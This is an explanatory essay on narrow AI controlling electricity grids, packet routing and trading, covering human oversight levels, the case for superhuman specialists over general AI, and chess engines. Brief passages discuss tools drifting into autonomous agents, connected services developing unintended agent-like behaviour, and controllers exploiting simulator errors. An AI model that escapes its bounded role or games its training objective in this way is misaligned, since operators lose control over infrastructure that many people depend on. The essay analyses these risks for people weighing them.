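# Narrow AI in critical infrastructure, from electricity grids to packet routing and high-speed trading

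## What narrow AI is and how it controls infrastructure

Since May 2025, software at Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's high-voltage grid, has bought balancing power without prior human approval. Balancing power is electricity that plants add or withhold at short notice so that generation matches consumption. The software forecasts the shortfall or surplus, picks the cheapest offers and activates them. Control-room operators watch the grid as a whole and check the results, as Steiner describes in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*.

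A narrow AI system is built for one task or domain and cannot take on others. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who also works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, writes in *Keep The Future Human* (2025) that a narrow system needs retraining for each new task. A general-purpose system such as ChatGPT, he writes, handles many tasks that nobody trained it for. The distinction is less clear in practice. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade generality from 0 to 5. They give AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, a 1, and a Waymo driverless car a 2, because driving combines many tasks in one domain. Most systems that run infrastructure belong at around 1 or 2.

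Superhuman means better than the best human experts on the measure being used. A well-known scale from researchers at Google DeepMind ranks systems against skilled adults: "expert" starts at the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" starts at the 99th, and "superhuman" means outperforming all of them. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scale and lists two chess-playing programs, Stockfish and AlphaZero, as superhuman narrow systems. Chess suits this ranking because winning is the only measure. A grid has several measures (cost, steadiness of frequency, outages, wear on equipment), and a system can beat every operator on cost without having been compared with them on the rest. Percentiles also require a group of people to compare against, and few people balance national grids.

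Critical infrastructure covers the systems whose failure quickly harms many people. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) follows European Union usage in defining it as physical or virtual systems essential to vital functions such as health, safety, security and economic well-being. A 2022 EU directive names eleven sectors, including energy, digital infrastructure, banking and finance. In finance, the directive covers bodies such as exchanges and clearing houses. A trading firm's algorithm acts on this infrastructure but is not itself part of it. Electricity and communications are especially important because most of the other sectors stop working without them. A failure in either can become a cascade, in which each failure overloads or disconnects the next part.

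### Narrow, autonomous and capable are different things

Narrowness refers to the limited range of tasks a system can do, autonomy to how far it acts without a person directing it, and capability to how well it performs. A system can have any one of these without the others. In the essay's chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre describes an auction-bidding bot as autonomous but neither general nor very capable, a small language model as general but neither autonomous nor very capable, and AlphaGo as capable but narrow and easy to control. A household thermostat is a simpler example of autonomy without capability, since it runs for years without anyone approving its actions but is no more intelligent than a switch.

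Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add a property that is important for infrastructure: efficacy, or how much a system can change its surroundings, weighted by how much those surroundings matter to people. AlphaGo scores 1 out of 5 because it can affect only a simulated board. The Waymo car scores 4. They reserve 5 for comprehensive control over physical environments, and one of their two examples is a controller of critical infrastructure. They acknowledge that the scores are rough guides, but a grid controller could clearly be as narrow as AlphaGo and still be at the opposite end of the scale for possible harm.

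This limits Aguirre's reassurance that the scope and behaviour of narrow systems are predictable even where their results are not. A chess program may play a move that no human foresaw, but it will go on playing chess. A grid controller will likewise keep to its task, but an action that no one foresaw may open a circuit breaker.

### The control loop

Engineers use the term "operational technology" for the computers that monitor and run physical processes. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, covers these systems. Their basic arrangement is the control loop, which consists of sensors, a controller, actuators and the signals between them, according to NIST's *Control Loop* entry.

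1. A sensor takes a measurement. In a house it is a thermometer on the wall. On a grid it is thousands of instruments reading voltage, current and frequency.
2. The controller turns the measurements into an estimate of the current state. The thermometer may hang in a draught, so its reading and the room's temperature can differ. Grid control centres run a calculation called state estimation, which finds the voltages and flows that best fit all the readings together, faulty ones included.
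3. The controller compares the estimate with a target, the set point, and chooses an action. A simple thermostat turns the boiler on below 19.5 degrees and off above 20.5.
4. An actuator carries the action out: a relay on the boiler, or a breaker or generator on the grid.
5. The physical system responds in its own time. Radiators stay hot after the boiler stops, so the room overshoots.
6. The sensor measures again, and the new reading mixes the effect of the action with whatever else has happened, such as somebody opening a door.

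Packet networks and markets fit the same pattern under a loose definition of "actuator". A router moves traffic to another path, or a trading program sends an order, and other routers or traders respond. In every case, control is harder than prediction because the physical system or market responds to what the controller does. A bad control action changes the next measurement and therefore the next action, whereas a bad weather forecast doesn't affect the weather.

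Learning can enter the control loop at three places. The most common on the grid is forecasting. *AI for the Grid*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes learned forecasts of demand from minutes to days ahead. Learning can also improve the estimate of the system's present state. For example, a power line can carry more current in cool or windy weather, and a model that uses local weather data can estimate the line's real limit where operators used to assume a fixed, cautious one. Finally, the learned part can choose the action itself. The system is then a learned controller in the full sense, because its behaviour comes from training rather than from rules that engineers wrote.

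News about AI "running" a grid rarely distinguishes learning from automatic control. The slides of Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025) describe a learned forecast followed by an economic optimisation, which finds the cheapest mix of offers to meet the forecast need. The Swiss system acts automatically, but only the forecast is learned. Forecasting errors still affect the grid through the purchases the optimisation makes.

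### How a controller learns

Suppose engineers want a thermostat that has the house at 20 degrees by seven in the morning for as little gas as possible. They first need an objective, the quantity that the system is to maximise or minimise. A plausible one is a total cost, summed over every minute of the day:

cost = gas burned + w × degrees below 20 while people are up

A person chooses the weight w by deciding how much comfort is worth. If w is too low, even the controller that scores best on this objective will leave the family cold.

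Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. Here the reward is the cost with a minus sign. The controller tries switching the boiler on at different times, each attempt earns a score, and the training procedure makes the better-scoring choices more likely. Doing this in a real house would take many cold mornings, so engineers use a simulator, a program that imitates the system under control. For the house, one line will do:

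next temperature = temperature + 0.2 × heater − 0.005 × (temperature − outside temperature)

Each step is a minute, and the heater is 1 when on and 0 when off. If the house starts at 16 degrees and it is freezing outside, the formula predicts that the house will take about 36 minutes to reach 20. A controller trained on such mornings learns to start the boiler at around 6:24. It can make ten thousand mistakes while learning this, because a simulator resets after each one.

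In a draughtier house that loses heat twice as fast, 0.005 becomes 0.01. The same controller still starts the boiler at 6:24, but the room is at only about 17 degrees at seven and never quite reaches 20, however long the boiler runs. The cause is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in training and the conditions in use, rather than a software bug. Swissgrid expected distribution shift in January 2026, when a new pricing rule was due to change how market participants behave and the forecasting model had two years of data from the old rule.

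Engineers have two precautions against such surprises. A safety shield is a separate check that blocks or replaces any action that would break a fixed limit. In the house, it could be a cut-out that stops the boiler at 26 degrees, whatever the controller has chosen. A fallback is a simpler, trusted way of operating, such as the old dial in the house, that takes over when people stop the learned controller.

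### Four degrees of authority

The same learned component can be nearly harmless or quite dangerous depending on what happens to its output. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser program that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions. We can distinguish four degrees of control, from displaying a number on a screen to acting on the grid.

A forecast-only system makes a prediction, and people decide how to respond. Even this use of AI is not routine on grids. CSIS cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 23% of grid operators reported using AI in daily operations such as load forecasting, while 70% reported using it for managing equipment and planning. Operators were sceptical about relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred software in an advisory role.

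With a recommendation, also called decision support, the system proposes an action and a person carries it out. GridOptions, one of the first AI tools in a grid control room, works this way. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes how it offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines within the next 24 hours, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. Operators given only one proposal can fall into accepting or rejecting it by habit. In air traffic control, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a 2026 framework for human oversight, lets the controller modify a recommendation as well as accept or override it.

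Under "action unless vetoed", the system announces what it is about to do and does it after a set delay unless a person objects. If the operator is busy elsewhere, the action goes ahead, whereas a recommendation would lapse.

In a closed loop, actions take effect without a person approving each one, and without a pause for objections. People may watch and may switch the system off, but by then the latest action has already happened. Swissgrid's software has this degree of authority. (Control engineers use "closed loop" more widely, for any arrangement with feedback, including one where a person turns the valve.)

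Much of the literature uses other terms, which only partly match these four degrees. Sharma and Pursiainen call a system human-in-the-loop when it cannot proceed without approval, and human-on-the-loop when it runs by itself under a supervisor who can interrupt it. The second label covers both the veto and the supervised closed loop, even though only the veto gives a person time to object before the system acts. Human-out-of-the-loop means no routine human involvement. Their remaining mode, human-in-command, means that people set the goals, safety limits and rules of engagement, which they can do whatever degree of authority the system has.

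An installation's degree of automation can also change. Sharma and Pursiainen expect systems to switch between modes or run several at once for different functions. Leyli-abadi and colleagues require that a highly automated system be able to drop to a lower level of automation after a fault. People can then intervene in fine detail, provided they can still do the work.

### How fast the decisions come

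Which degrees of authority are practical depends first of all on time. The figures below are orders of magnitude.

| Setting | Decision | Time available or typical |
|---|---|---|
| High-speed trading | Place or cancel an order after a price moves | Microseconds |
| Packet networks | Switch to a backup path when a link fails | Milliseconds |
| Packet networks | Work out new routes or shift traffic between them | Seconds to minutes |
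| Electricity grid | Correct the balance with automatic reserves | Seconds to minutes |
| Electricity grid | Activate slower reserves, relieve overloaded lines | Minutes to hours |
| A person | Recognise a familiar alarm and respond | Seconds |
| A person | Understand an unfamiliar situation and choose an action | Minutes |

A trading program that reacts in ten microseconds could react 200,000 times in the two seconds that a quick person needs to notice something and press a button. People therefore can't approve or veto each order, and can only set limits beforehand and stop the program afterwards. Some grid decisions, outside the range in the table, are also too fast for people. Protective relays disconnect faulty equipment within a fraction of a second, mostly by fixed rules and without any learning. Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation for millisecond load balancing and for stopping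 cascading electrical failures, where people are physically too slow, provided that the design includes safeguards that make it safe.

At the slow end, an operator has hours to compare options when planning for tomorrow's overloaded lines, so speed is no reason to remove the operator. Swissgrid's case lies between the fast and slow extremes. Its operators had activated balancing power by hand for decades, so they were evidently fast enough. But by Steiner's account, they didn't have time on a busy shift to analyse all the data and find the cheapest option every time. The company automated activation to save money and relieve its staff, rather than because it was physically necessary, and those benefits have to be weighed against any problems the operators used to catch.

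## The proposal to build a superhuman specialist for every sector

Swissgrid automated one purchasing decision on one grid. Some writers on AI safety have a much bigger idea: build narrow systems that are superhuman at their own jobs, use them wherever they help, and leave superhuman general-purpose AI unbuilt, either for now or for good. Applied to infrastructure, this means a superhuman specialist for every major sector. The argument goes like this:

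1. If a task has a calculable measure of success, developers can train a system to do it better than any person.
2. The important work in society's major sectors consists mostly of such tasks.
3. People can control a specialist more easily than a general system.
4. Society can therefore have most of the benefits of AI without superhuman general AI.

None of the writers discussed here quite makes the whole argument. They defend the claims about training and control, but take most of their examples from science and medicine. They say least about whether running a grid or a payment system consists of measurable tasks, which is the most important premise for infrastructure.

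### The argument from safety

Aguirre (2024) argues in *Close the Gates* that if people can specify a task precisely, for example with a calculable measure of success, they can probably train a machine to do it, generally better than people do. His examples are Go, chess, poker and drone racing. He also makes the stronger claim that people can probably construct such a measure for nearly any discrete, well-defined task that a person can do. Even if a good measure leads to a good system, people may not be able to write one for an electricity grid. Engineers would have to decide how much cheaper electricity must get to justify a slightly higher chance of a blackout. Chess programmers never faced such a choice, so the case for building specialists in other sectors depends heavily on how closely those sectors resemble chess.

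In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre says he thinks humanity can get nearly all the benefits it wants without superhuman general systems. He supports this with examples rather than an estimate. He argues that better nuclear physics doesn't require an artificial physicist, because we already have physicists and can give them better tools. He accepts that some cures would arrive later, and considers this a real loss. But he thinks waiting is still the better choice, since people can build general AI later if they learn to do it safely, and may not be able to undo a disaster. That argument for delay would hold even if specialist systems delivered less than he hopes.

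He sets a demanding standard for control. He wants people to stay centrally involved and make the key decisions. Where a system acts by itself, he wants its developers to guarantee limits on what it can do, and by a guarantee he means a probability together with a reason to believe it. Asked whether we can manage powerful tools of this kind, he answers "a clear...maybe". He mainly discusses the dangers of weapons knowledge, impersonation, lost jobs and manipulation. He only briefly mentions automation that does a job badly, which is the main worry with a grid controller.

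Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre, makes a similar case in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He defines "tool AI" as AI that stays under human control and helps people reach particular goals, and he says it can do almost everything people are currently excited about. Because control is part of the definition, it remains an open question whether a particular grid controller counts as a tool. It might, even in a closed loop, since one of Tegmark's examples is autonomous driving.

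Tegmark wants legally binding safety standards for AI tools, with stricter standards for more dangerous ones. He points out that regulators already set quantitative requirements for very dangerous products, and gives the example of a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour for jet engines. That limit is one failure in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running. But the proposal calls for many specialists, and a country with 100 controllers that each just met the jet-engine standard should expect a failure about every 14 months.

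Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, goes further than either of them. In a September 2026 interview on the podcast *The Great Simplification*, he called for a permanent ban on general superintelligence and said that narrow systems would bring "all the economic and knowledge benefits". He had already argued for such systems in the Foresight Institute's podcast episode *The Case for Narrow AI* (2024). His model is protein folding, in which developers train an advanced system to solve a single problem and a person uses the results.

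Yampolskiy trusts narrow tools because people can test them. A tester can list the likely mistakes of a flight-booking tool, such as choosing a departure after the date when the traveller has to arrive, but nobody knows what mistakes to list for a system that invents new physics. This argument works well for flight booking, where someone can check the whole itinerary before paying for it, and fairly well for decision support on a grid. It works less well for a closed loop, where the action has already changed the flows on the lines by the time anyone checks it.

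### The argument from efficiency

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) make a similar recommendation in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, but for reasons other than safety. Their co-authors are Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. They argue that resources are finite, so a system that concentrates on one task will typically outperform one that must also cover unrelated tasks. Their main example is AlphaFold, which made large gains in predicting protein structures because its developers designed and trained it for that problem.

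The proposal also argues that people are bad at chess. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best human player ever, yet ordinary computers play far better, so by this argument he is good only by human standards. If that's right, the best human performance may be a low bar in other fields too, and grid operators may be nowhere near the limit of what is possible. But the example compares a machine with a person, so it doesn't show whether a specialised machine will beat a general one.

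For that, Goldfeder and colleagues appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem concerns procedures that search for a good option by trying one after another without repeats. In symbols, for any two such procedures A and B,

Σ P(d | f, m, A) = Σ P(d | f, m, B)

where f is one way of assigning scores to the options, m is the number of tries, d is the list of scores found, and the sum runs over every possible f. Averaged over all conceivable problems, then, no procedure does better than any other.

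For example, suppose an engineer can set a controller to low, medium or high, and each setting either works or doesn't. That makes eight possible patterns. Any one setting works in four of them, and at least one of any two settings works in six, so no order of trying them is better than another. Now suppose she knows that medium works whenever low or high does. Only five patterns remain. Medium works in four of them, while low and high each work in two, so she should start with medium. Her advantage comes entirely from knowing something about the problem.

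The theorem shows that no method of learning or search is best for every problem, and that doing better than chance requires assumptions. It does not show that a specialist will run a grid better than a general model. The tasks people care about, such as running a grid that obeys physical laws, are a tiny and highly structured part of all conceivable problems, and a general model can exploit that structure too.

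Whether the separate argument about finite resources holds depends on the budgets. A general system that divides its training evenly among 50 unrelated tasks spends a fiftieth on each, so it should lose to a specialist with the same total budget. If its budget is more than 50 times the specialist's, it spends more on the specialist's task than the specialist does. AI companies spend far more on general models than any grid operator would spend on a controller. Training on several tasks can also help when they share an underlying structure, though it can hurt when they conflict, as Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge. Forecasting demand and estimating how much current a line can carry both depend on the weather, so learning one might well help with the other.

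Goldfeder and colleagues also want to go beyond narrow systems, to AI that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and at useful tasks people can't do. They would measure progress by how fast it learns. Such a system could produce a specialist for every sector. It would also come close to the full general AI that Aguirre wants nobody to build, because his definition includes acquiring new skills. The efficiency argument supports specialisation, but not abstaining from general AI.

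### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had worked out a version of the idea years earlier. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job. One of those jobs is developing new services. He argues that together the systems could do everything people hope for from a single general agent, without any one of them pursuing broad goals of its own.

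Drexler thinks a service can have knowledge from outside its field. A superb translation system might need extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would use that knowledge only to translate a text and would stop when the translation was done. He also separates development from use. Developers can use enormous computing power to build a system, then release a stable, thoroughly tested product that doesn't rewrite itself. On a grid, one service might forecast demand, a second might propose purchases and an independently built third might check the proposal for mistakes.

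Translation is an easy case, though, because each job ends, whereas a grid runs continuously and an action at noon affects which actions are possible at one o'clock. Drexler himself sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. He warns that connected services could develop risky agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, so testing each specialist separately would not be enough. He also expects good services to make dangerous general agents easier to build, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that specialists will keep general AI away.

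### Will the tools stay tools?

In many of these examples, a person reads the output and decides what to do. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that this arrangement is unstable. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, uses "tool" more strictly than Tegmark does, for a system that only supplies information. An agent acts on it. (An agent can still be narrow: a trading program that places its own orders is one.)

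Part of the argument is about speed. If people account for a share h of the time a decision takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times faster. When a human reviewer takes half the time, even infinitely fast software only doubles the speed. In high-speed trading, a reviewer would take nearly all of the time, and a firm that kept one would go out of business. But an operator planning tomorrow's line loads can spend ten minutes on a review and lose almost nothing. The pressure to automate for speed therefore varies greatly between sectors, and it isn't the only pressure, since Swissgrid automated a decision that its operators were fast enough to make.

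Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, by Gwern's account, the humans' mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games. Chess players could see this because every game has a result. A grid operator who overrides a recommendation seldom finds out what would have happened if they had followed it, so a company could remove its operators too early, or keep them too long, without knowing.

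Gwern also argues that agents learn better. Records of expert behaviour have large gaps because experts avoid the worst situations, so a system trained only on them may be hopeless outside routine use. This is a serious point for grids, since operators' logs contain very few blackouts. A system that learns by trying actions will cause many blackouts and find out what follows, but it can do this in a simulator. Most of Gwern's other examples, such as a system choosing its own training data, also concern freedom during training. None of this training requires giving the finished system authority to open a circuit breaker.

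Drexler answers the commercial argument by saying that customers pay for services. He argues that military and economic competition reward a system that drives well or designs a good spacecraft, and he sees little extra value in an open-ended agent that modifies itself. His view is closer to the commercial argument than it looks, because a trading program that places its own orders would also count as one of his bounded services. Competition can push a specialist from making recommendations to acting on its own without making it any less narrow. Language models are different. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It's online supplement to a book about AI risk, says that companies are making general models more agentic because it makes business sense, and predicts that AI systems will behave more like agents as training makes them more effective.

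Gwern concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about correlated failures may slow or stop the adoption of agents. All three apply to critical infrastructure, so a rule that keeps a person in charge of certain grid decisions could well last. But someone would have to keep defending it, because dropping it would save money.

### Narrow systems that do great harm

Even a specialist that stays within its task can cause a disaster. Aguirre compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger to argue that a tool, though not inherently unsafe, isn't necessarily safe. He also concedes that narrow systems, because they are narrow, may have weaknesses that appear in unusual cases or that an attacker can exploit.

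Centralisation would make these weaknesses much more serious. A single AI system may be the most efficient way to manage a national grid or a large part of the internet, but one bug or virus could then take down a service that everything else depends on. This risk is arguably not too worrying, because it is easy to foresee, people already distrust AI and doubt its robustness, and societies have ordinary ways of handling foreseeable technical risks, such as regulation and backup systems.

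That reply is fairly convincing for a grid, which has an operator who can refuse to depend on one system. It is weaker for markets, where no single firm is in charge and a trader might use narrow AI to manipulate prices without anyone's permission. The "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, showed how fragile markets can be. The normal mechanisms did operate afterwards, and regulators introduced new rules, but these failed to protect investors in another crash on 24 August 2015, when the prices of many exchange-traded funds diverged from the value of the funds' holdings.

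### General models in the control room

Another objection is that general models may become better than specialists at every task, in which case a sector that insists on narrow systems would get worse performance. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that a general model does best when it specialises internally. They note that some large models already send each query to a particular subset of their parameters, and take this as an acknowledgement that specialisation works. That may be so, but an operator who buys such a model still gets a general system's unpredictability.

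Grid operators have begun to bring general-purpose language models into their control rooms, though in modest roles. In July 2025 California's grid operator announced a trial of Genie, generative AI software from the company OATI, to search reports of equipment outages for important details, which engineers had been doing by hand. A year earlier, the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory had proposed a more ambitious assistant called eGridGPT. Its language model reads operating procedures and suggests actions, a physics-based simulation of the grid tests them, and the operator makes the final decision. Neither system allows the language model to operate equipment by itself.

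These assistants take over reading and searching, which no load forecaster or purchasing program could do, and leave the calculation of power flows to software built for it, so they are not replacing specialised controllers. Their use is therefore little evidence of whether a general model would control a grid better than a specialist, since nobody has put one in control of a grid. General models could also affect control indirectly, by helping engineers write and train the specialists. Drexler's scheme allows for this because it separates the system that develops a controller from the controller itself. A utility could then run a narrow, stable product on its grid and still depend on general AI to build it, which is not what Aguirre or Yampolskiy has in mind.

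## How chess engines became superhuman and what other domains lack

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and chess programs have kept improving since. For two decades programmers wrote down what strong players knew and added very fast calculation. In 2017 DeepMind showed that a program could do even better starting from the rules alone. Both approaches depend on features of chess that power grids and stock markets only partly share.

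### Searching ahead

A chess engine starts from a position, which consists of the pieces on the board, whose turn it is, and a few facts about earlier moves, such as whether a player may still castle. There are typically about 35 legal moves. The engine works out the position after each one, then the positions after each reply, and so on. If each side's turn counts as one move, there are about 1.5 million sequences four moves long, so the engine has to stop at some point and estimate how good the resulting positions are, which programmers call evaluation.

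Timothy Lee, a journalist who built a chess program with classmates in 2001, describes a crude way to evaluate a position in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. The program counts pieces, with a queen worth nine points, a rook five, and so on. It then chooses a move using minimax search, which works backwards from the evaluations and assumes that White will always pick the highest score available and Black the lowest.

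Suppose White can play move A or move B. Black has two possible replies to each, and White has two possible moves after each reply. The engine looks three moves ahead and scores the eight final positions, using positive scores for those where White is better off.

| White's first move | Black's reply | Scores after White's two possible next moves | White would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First | +9 or +1 | +9 |
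| A | Second | −3 or −2 | −2 |
| B | First | +1 or 0 | +1 |
| B | Second | +2 or −4 | +2 |

Black would answer A with the second reply and B with the first, so A is worth −2, B is worth +1, and White should play B. Move A leads to the best of the eight positions only if Black blunders. If the evaluations are right, B gives White at least +1 whatever Black does.

The engine can also skip some of the work, without ever changing the answer, by using a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning. If it has already found that B is worth +1, and then finds that Black's second reply to A limits White to −2, it can reject A without examining the other reply.

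The strongest chess engines of 2016 were elaborate versions of the same idea. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, the 2016 champion, scored a position by adding up features such as pawn structure and king safety. People designed the features and set their weights partly by hand. Stockfish also had a book of openings and a table of perfect play for endings with six or fewer pieces, and it examined 70 million positions a second.

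### Learning from self-play

The program that Silver and colleagues introduced, AlphaZero, had none of this expert knowledge. It had the rules, a search procedure and a neural network, which is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. It learned by playing against itself in a loop:

1. The network takes in a position and puts out two things: a probability for each move, and a value between −1 and +1 that predicts the result of the game. The parameters start out random, so at first both are worthless.
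2. A search tries out 800 continuations from the position. It favours moves that the network considers probable, moves that have led to good values so far, and moves that it has seldom tried.
3. The program counts how often the search chose each move. Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 20%, but the search, having looked at what follows, chose it 600 times out of 800. The search's figure for that move is 75%.
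4. The program picks a move according to these figures and repeats the process for the other side until the game ends. A win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards the search's figures (here from 20% towards 75%) and its values move towards the actual results. The next games use the improved network.

Because the network guides the search, a better network makes the next search better too, and that search gives the network something better to learn from. In symbols, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

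(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game and v is the value the network predicted. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. In the second term, π(a) is the probability the search assigned to move a and p(a) is the probability the network assigned to it. This term is smallest when the two agree. The last term discourages very large parameters θ, and c sets how strongly.

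AlphaZero played 44 million training games in nine hours, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate them. A person playing one-hour games around the clock would need about 5,000 years. It overtook Stockfish after four hours. In a match of 100 games at a minute per move, the fully trained program won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second. It was not unbeatable: in a longer series of 1,200 games against Stockfish, it lost 24, according to the forum essay *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*

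Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm for Go and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, but they trained a separate network for each game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess can't play Go well. The method is therefore general even though each trained network is narrow. Engineers who want a specialist system for every sector might be able to reuse the method, but they would still need to supply whatever the rules of chess supplied to AlphaZero.

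### How far ahead the engines are

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which rise and fall with results against other rated players. A strong club player has about 1800, as Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, notes. The top human rating in December 2026 is Magnus Carlsen's 2804, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Wikipedia's *Stockfish (chess)* gives the engine an estimated 3653 in June 2026, which is 849 points more. The Elo formula turns a gap into an expected score for the weaker player, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw:

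expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

For Carlsen against Stockfish, 10^(849/400) is about 133, so his expected score is 1/134, or 0.75 points in 100 games. That is equivalent to three draws and no wins in 200 games.

The calculation is approximate because engines are rated on games against other engines, and people on games against other people. Engine ratings also vary between lists. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates the same version of Stockfish at 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, both for variants of chess with shuffled starting positions. Even if the true gap were 200 points smaller, Carlsen would still expect to score only about two points in 100 games. Engines are also still improving, and Stockfish's developers report that the version they released in September 2026 gained up to 44 points over the previous one.

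### Five conditions that chess meets

AlphaZero owed much of its success to the nature of chess. The rules are an exact simulator, so a program can compute the position after any sequence of moves. The rules also define a win, so everyone accepts the objective. Practice games require only computing, and a program can play as many as its owners will pay for. The rules stay the same, and both players see the whole board. Finally, a mistake can lose only a game, and the board can then be reset.

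| Condition | Electricity grid | Packet routing | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact simulator | Partly: engineers know the physics of power flow well, but can't predict every fault or change in demand. | Partly: software can imitate routers and links closely, but not all the users and programs that send traffic. | No: past prices do not show how other traders would have answered a different order. |
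| Objective everyone accepts | No: someone has to decide how much cost or wear on equipment is worth a lower risk of blackouts. | Partly: everyone wants fast, reliable delivery, but operators must choose whose traffic suffers when links are full. | Only within the firm: a trader can count profit exactly, but may earn it in ways that make the market less stable. |
| Unlimited free trials | Only in simulation, because nobody can reset a live grid after a blackout. | Mostly in simulation, though operators can also try some changes on a small share of live traffic. | No: replaying old data is nearly free, but finding out how the market responds costs money. |
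| Fixed rules, full state visible | No: physics stays the same, but plants, demand and market rules change, and instruments give an incomplete picture. | No: traffic and equipment change, and an operator sees little of what happens inside other networks. | No: traders conceal their plans and change them when someone else's strategy starts to work. |
| A mistake costs only a game | No: a wrong action can cut off homes and hospitals. | No: a bad route can cut off many services, even if operators reverse it within minutes. | No: a faulty program can lose a firm's money and disturb prices for everyone else. |

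None of the three sectors fully meets any of the conditions, although a trading firm comes close on the objective. Even a small shortfall can matter a lot, particularly in the simulator, because a search for the best-scoring option tends to find errors in the scoring. Silver and colleagues note that minimax carries the largest evaluation errors up to the final choice, while AlphaZero's search averages over many positions, so the errors tend to cancel out.

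Averaging helps much less if the errors are all in the same direction. Suppose a grid simulator assumes that power plants respond faster than they do. Every plan that relies on a quick response will look better than it is, and training will favour those plans. More practice in the same simulator would make the controller better at exploiting the error.

Trading is the hardest case. Suppose a share traded at $10.00 and rose to $10.05 a minute later. If a developer replays the record and lets a program "buy" 50,000 shares at $10.00, the program appears to make $2,500. But if only 5,000 shares were on offer at that price, the rest would have cost more, and other traders might have noticed the buying and raised their prices. At an average price of $10.06, the program would have lost $500. The record can't show whether the program would have made or lost money, because nobody sent the order. It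 is a fair guide for orders too small to move the price, so the problem is worst for the firms with the most influence on the market.

Self-play wouldn't solve the problem either. In the minimax example, White could count on at least +1 against any opponent, because chess has two players and one's gain is the other's loss. A program that finds good moves against its own best replies is therefore also well prepared for other opponents, though engines do have blind spots. A market has many participants with different aims, and a program that practises against copies of itself mainly learns how its copies behave. When a strategy makes money, real traders also copy it or trade against it, and the old data become a worse guide.

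### Weather forecasting succeeded without an exact simulator

Weather forecasters don't have an exact simulator either, and they can't see the full state of the atmosphere. Traditional models use supercomputers to solve the equations of the atmosphere approximately. AI models instead learn from decades of records how quantities such as pressure, wind and temperature develop, as the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* explains. These records partly make up for the lack of an exact simulator. Daily scoring makes up for much of the remaining gap, because forecasters can soon check their forecasts against the observed weather.

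Researchers can test a new weather model on an old storm and get a fair score because a forecast, unlike a control action, doesn't affect what happens next. A grid's records show only what followed from the decisions its operators made. Forecasting electricity demand therefore resembles weather forecasting much more than choosing which power line to disconnect does.

Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) summarises a paper that its researchers published in *Nature* in August. They trained a model on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. On average, its three-day forecasts of a storm's track, intensity and wind extent were as accurate as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. The model produces a 15-day forecast in under a minute on one specialised chip, so forecasters can look at 1,000 possible futures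 for each storm. Its grid points are 28 kilometres apart, much farther than in traditional intensity models, and its developers don't fully understand why such a coarse grid is enough.

Outside researchers have confirmed the advantage in forecasting storm tracks. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared several AI models with the leading European physics-based system. DeepMind's model gave better probabilistic location forecasts for 90% of the 2025 storms they evaluated, although the AI models were still weak on intensity and on how widely their forecasts spread.

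DeepMind's model has also predicted storm tracks more accurately than human forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports results up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. The model's track errors were smaller than those of the center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days, and its intensity forecasts were about as accurate. The figures come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center who also co-wrote the *Nature* paper.

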